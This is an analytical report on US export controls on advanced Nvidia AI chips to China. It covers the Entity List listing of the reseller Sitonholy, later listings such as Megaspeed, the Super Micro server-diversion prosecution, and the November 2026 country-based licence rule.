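Nvidia has mainly responded that the quantities are too small to matter. Its spokesman John Rizzo told the newspaper that advanced AI systems typically run on networks of 100,000 chips or more, far above the numbers in WireScreen's records. He called the idea that the military relied on a small number of Nvidia chips "silly" and said China had "millions to spare" of its own. In April 2024, when Reuters found restricted chips in Chinese tenders, Nvidia similarly said those purchases were "a negligible fraction of the products sold worldwide", according to a report carried by the South China Morning Post.

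This is a fair point about training the largest AI models. The biggest contract in WireScreen's study, awarded by the National University of Defense Technology for 396 million yuan (about $55 million), was for a cluster of 474 computers. Even if each computer had eight AI chips, a common design, the cluster would have fewer than 4,000. McFaul and Bresnick accept that it is impossible to tell from procurement documents how widely the PLA uses American chips, and many of the documents they read required domestic technology. This is a change from 2020, when CSET found no military orders for high-end Chinese-designed AI chips.

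But many military uses need far fewer than 100,000 chips. In January 2024 a cyber unit in Beijing asked for four servers with A100s that could run hashcat, a program for cracking passwords. McFaul and Bresnick found that in May 2025 a military laboratory requested sixteen H100s for research that involved running two Chinese language models that other organizations had trained. Costello responded to Nvidia by asking how many of its advanced chips the company considered it acceptable for the PLA to have.

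An Nvidia spokesperson told The Wire China in July that any company can join Nvidia's partner network and that a member does not necessarily receive products from Nvidia. That may be true of many small firms in the directory, but it is less convincing for a former elite partner like Sitonholy, since Nvidia says elite partners "represent the deepest level of partnership".

The number of chips sold affects how much a sale helped China's military, but it has little bearing on whether BIS could list the seller, because the Entity List standard sets no minimum. If BIS had evidence that Sitonholy was trying to fill an order like the one from Guangdong with American hardware, a dozen accelerators could have been enough to list the company.

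## What happened after the listing

The listing probably ended Sitonholy's business with Nvidia, but the evidence is thin and most of it dates from the first few days. Two days after the rule, unnamed people told the South China Morning Post that the company had in effect lost its Nvidia distributorship, and predicted that it would have to sell mostly Chinese chips. The newspaper could not reach Sitonholy and did not know whether Nvidia would fill orders that customers had already placed through the company.

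The forecast was reasonable because Sitonholy already sold a substitute, Huawei's Ascend 910B, which reached about 70 percent of the A100's performance in various tests.

The main later evidence comes from Nvidia, which told The Wire China in June 2026 that it had not done business with Sitonholy for several years. Nvidia has an interest in saying so, and "several years" is vague. The listing was 26 months old by then, so the two companies could have stopped doing business before it. That would be hard to reconcile with the South China Morning Post's description of Sitonholy as a reseller that had kept its elite status year after year. If they stopped in or soon after April 2024, both accounts fit. If Nvidia did stop all sales at that point, it went further than the law required, because an H20 shipped directly from Taiwan to Sitonholy did not ordinarily need a licence at the time.

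There is even less evidence about the predicted move to Chinese chips. Since the listing, neither Sitonholy nor its customers appear to have published accounts, a product catalogue, a tender result or anything else that would show how much of its business is now in domestic hardware.

### Earlier listings of AI chip companies

The April 2024 rule was an early use of the Entity List against companies accused of supplying AI chips to China's military, but BIS had already listed Chinese AI chip companies on military grounds in December 2022. That month it added 36 entities in China and Japan, most of them for acquiring or trying to acquire US-origin items to support China's military modernization. *Export restrictions imposed on 36 entities*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes many of the 36 as "major artificial intelligence chip research and development, manufacturing,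 and sales entities" with close government ties.

BIS gave Sitonholy the same reason sixteen months later. It used the wording again in March 2025 for 27 Chinese companies with links to activities such as hypersonic weapons development, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Further Restricts China's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025). Because BIS uses this stock phrase for both chip companies and missile research, the absence of AI chips from the April 2024 rule is weak evidence that it had other goods in mind. The odd reference to "U.S.-origin items" may just be standard drafting.

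As a reseller, Sitonholy also differed from the best-known companies that BIS had listed before it. On 17 October 2023 BIS listed Biren and Moore Threads, two Chinese designers of AI chips, and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all. Neither designer owns a chip factory, so each sends its designs to a foundry, a contract manufacturer that makes the chips and ships them back. BIS marked the 13 entries with footnote 4, so a foundry needs a licence to send these companies the finished chips, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* explains.

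A reseller is much easier to replace than a foundry. Very few foundries can make advanced chips, so a restriction on them can stop a designer's product altogether unless a factory in China can take over the work. Sitonholy sold the same A100 as any other distributor, and Nvidia had more than 120 partners in China as late as July 2026. Listing Sitonholy removed one route to the chips and left the others open, at least to buyers who could find a seller with stock.

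### The listings of March 2025 and November 2026

In March 2025 BIS added 80 entities in a single day, for reasons ranging from nuclear activities to the training of Chinese military pilots. Twelve were developing advanced AI, supercomputers or AI chips for users with close ties to China's military industry. The closest parallel to Sitonholy is two Chinese companies that BIS listed for selling products to parties already on the list, including Huawei and its chip design arm, HiSilicon. BIS did not name any of Sitonholy's customers, as it did for these two companies.

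On 23 November 2026 BIS added seven companies to the Entity List, including Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that had long been one of Nvidia's bigger customers. *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), a report by the small news site Bot Mutiny, quotes the rule as citing a significant risk of "the diversion of advanced computing commodities to unauthorized end uses or end users".

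| Date | Parties | Location | Reason BIS gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Biren, Moore Threads and their subsidiaries | China | Developing advanced computing chips |
| April 2024 | Sitonholy and Beijing Anwise | China | Acquiring and attempting to acquire US-origin items for China's military modernization |
| March 2025 | 12 developers of AI, supercomputers and AI chips | China (11) and Taiwan (1) | Working for users in China with close ties to the military industry |
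| March 2025 | Two sellers | China | Selling to listed parties, including Huawei and HiSilicon |
| November 2026 | Megaspeed and six others | Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand | Significant risk of diverting advanced computing commodities |

The 2026 rule is clearer than the 2024 rule about the goods but more cautious about what the companies did. BIS accused Sitonholy and Beijing Anwise of past conduct, but it accused Megaspeed only of posing a risk and did not assert that any chips had been diverted.

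The possible effect of each listing depended partly on where the company was. Sitonholy is in China, where sales of the A100 and H100 to any buyer already needed a licence. A company in Singapore with no parent in China could ordinarily buy the same chips without one until 19 November 2026, when a new rule for five countries took effect. If BIS had listed Megaspeed a year earlier, it could have imposed a licence requirement on the most powerful chips where none existed. BIS instead listed Megaspeed four days after the new rule had imposed that requirement.

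The 2026 rule also covers a corporate group, whereas Sitonholy's entry names one company and no affiliates. The rule lists three Megaspeed companies, two Malaysian companies called Speedmatrix and MSFusion, and Swiftdata, the Singapore company that now owns Megaspeed. The seventh name, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The rule does not mention Alibaba, but Liang (2026), in *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*, noted that Apex's registered address is a building leased by Alibaba and its shopping unit Lazada.

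Much more evidence is public about these companies than about Sitonholy. *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes corporate and customs records obtained by Bloomberg. Apex signed a service agreement with Megaspeed in January 2024 and paid it up to nearly $474 million in advance that June, with Speedmatrix shares as collateral. Megaspeed began importing Nvidia chips within a week. A person close to Alibaba told Bloomberg that the payment was a deposit for rented computing power, a common arrangement for new cloud companies that want a guaranteed customer before they buy chips.

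The records are good evidence that Alibaba's money helped Megaspeed get started. They do not show that chips were diverted, because Alibaba can rent chips that stay in a data centre in Southeast Asia. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips. Even if that is true, it does not fully answer BIS, which can list a company for the risk it poses in future.

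US officials also disclosed more. In a joint statement on 17 November, the Commerce and Justice departments said Commerce had opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and inspected a site with Singaporean law enforcement the following month. The Justice Department then took over the criminal side. Bot Mutiny knew of no charges against Megaspeed when the listing was announced, and the company has denied wrongdoing.

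### Prosecution and the Super Micro case

A criminal case requires far more detail than a listing. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to send AI servers to China without a licence: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the California server maker Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. Super Micro is not a defendant.

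The Department of Justice alleges in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* that an unnamed company in Southeast Asia ordered the servers as if for its own use. Many were allegedly assembled in the United States and shipped through Taiwan to that company, which had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent on to China. According to the department, the company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

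To hide this, the defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of dummy servers for auditors to count. Before a Commerce Department inspection, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers onto the dummies. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) adds that the indictment describes false leases and a "friendly" auditor and identifies the chips as Nvidia's B200, H100 and H200.

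To convict a defendant, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the person knowingly joined an agreement to break the law. For the export charge, they must also prove that the person acted wilfully, which broadly means knowing that the conduct was unlawful. They do not have to trace every server to a buyer in China, because the charges are for conspiracy. BIS needed only reasonable cause, a much lower standard, to list Sitonholy.

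A similar case over Sitonholy's known military contracts would be difficult. The Titan V cards of 2020 probably needed no licence, so there may have been no export violation to conspire in. For the 2022 award in Guangdong, prosecutors would need the product model, the shipment date and evidence that someone knew a licence was required.

Prosecutors also need defendants they can arrest. Officers arrested Liaw and Sun in California, but Chang, a citizen of Taiwan, was still a fugitive when the Justice Department announced the charges. Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026) reported Liaw's plea. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reported that Sun pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including a conspiracy to obstruct justice that was not among the three original charges. Sun's plea confirms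 a criminal scheme but does not establish Liaw's part in it. The indictment does not charge the Southeast Asian company or the buyers in China. BIS could put companies like these on the Entity List without arresting anyone.

### Does naming companies work?

Critics usually say that a buyer who loses one reseller finds another, which is what Senator Lankford meant by "whack-a-mole". There is some evidence for this. In May and June 2025, more than a year after BIS listed Sitonholy, the Chinese company Sharetronic invoiced a Shenzhen subsidiary for 276 Super Micro servers and 32 Dell servers, worth $92 million in all. The Super Micro model was built for the H100 or H200. The invoices do not specify the chips, but every chip option for either server model needed a US licence at the time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*.

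Sharetronic said its equipment came through legal channels, and Dell said it had no record of the sales. Even if the servers were smuggled, the invoices are more relevant to the general controls on such chips than to the Entity List. Nothing connects Sharetronic's customers to Sitonholy's former ones. But the case suggests that a large Chinese seller could still get restricted hardware after Sitonholy was listed.

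The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) cited "diversion concerns" when it extended its restrictions to the subsidiaries of listed companies, in a rule it later suspended. By March 2025, the Entity List could also include addresses with a high risk of diversion, which helps against shell companies that change their names but keep the same office.

Officials argue that a listing warns every seller at once and makes it harder for the company to operate. The Star's *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) notes that listed companies can struggle to get American spare parts, software updates and licences for intellectual property. These difficulties would matter much more to Sitonholy, which has to support the hardware it sells, than to a shell company that exists for one shipment.

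Megaspeed fits this argument poorly because it was listed so late. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025, a month after investigators asked for its records and 17 months before BIS listed it. A private inquiry to one supplier may have done more than the public notice, although it could not have warned other suppliers.

The delay caused a dispute in Washington. According to *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026), four departments had wanted the company listed for months, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that "commerce has the pen." The committee can add a company by majority vote, but his remark suggests that in practice the Commerce Department can hold up a listing that other departments support.

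Neither side has the evidence to settle the argument. The purchase records from 2026 show that military units kept asking for Nvidia chips, as one would expect whether or not the listings worked. A better test would be whether those units paid more, waited longer or accepted weaker chips because a particular reseller was on the list. There are no public figures on any of these for Sitonholy's military customers.

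### From companies to countries

On 19 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes these countries as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements.

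The rule addresses one weakness of listing companies by name. If BIS lists a Singapore intermediary and its owners set up a new company in Malaysia, the new company needs a licence for advanced chips from its first order, before BIS has heard of it. The rule also burdens honest buyers, since an ordinary Malaysian data centre now needs a licence for those chips too.

The November 2026 rule is a partial turn towards controls by destination. It extends an old method to more countries, since the AI chip controls of October 2022 already applied to China as a whole. BIS had tried to go much further in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, which set a worldwide licence requirement, but it never enforced that rule, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinds it. BIS also still lists individual companies. It added Megaspeed to the Entity List four days after the November 2026 rule took effect,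 and in that rule it threatens to list foreign companies that help evade the controls.

Smugglers can still move to a sixth country. The rule allows the Commerce Secretary to add more countries after consulting other officials, and it warns that governments that tolerate evasion could face consequences such as import restrictions. How much help Washington will get is uncertain. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that Singapore does not want companies to use it to evade American controls and that it assists with US checks. But IANS's *US curbs exports to Megaspeed, Alibaba unit* (2026) also quotes him as saying, "We do not enforce America's export controls."
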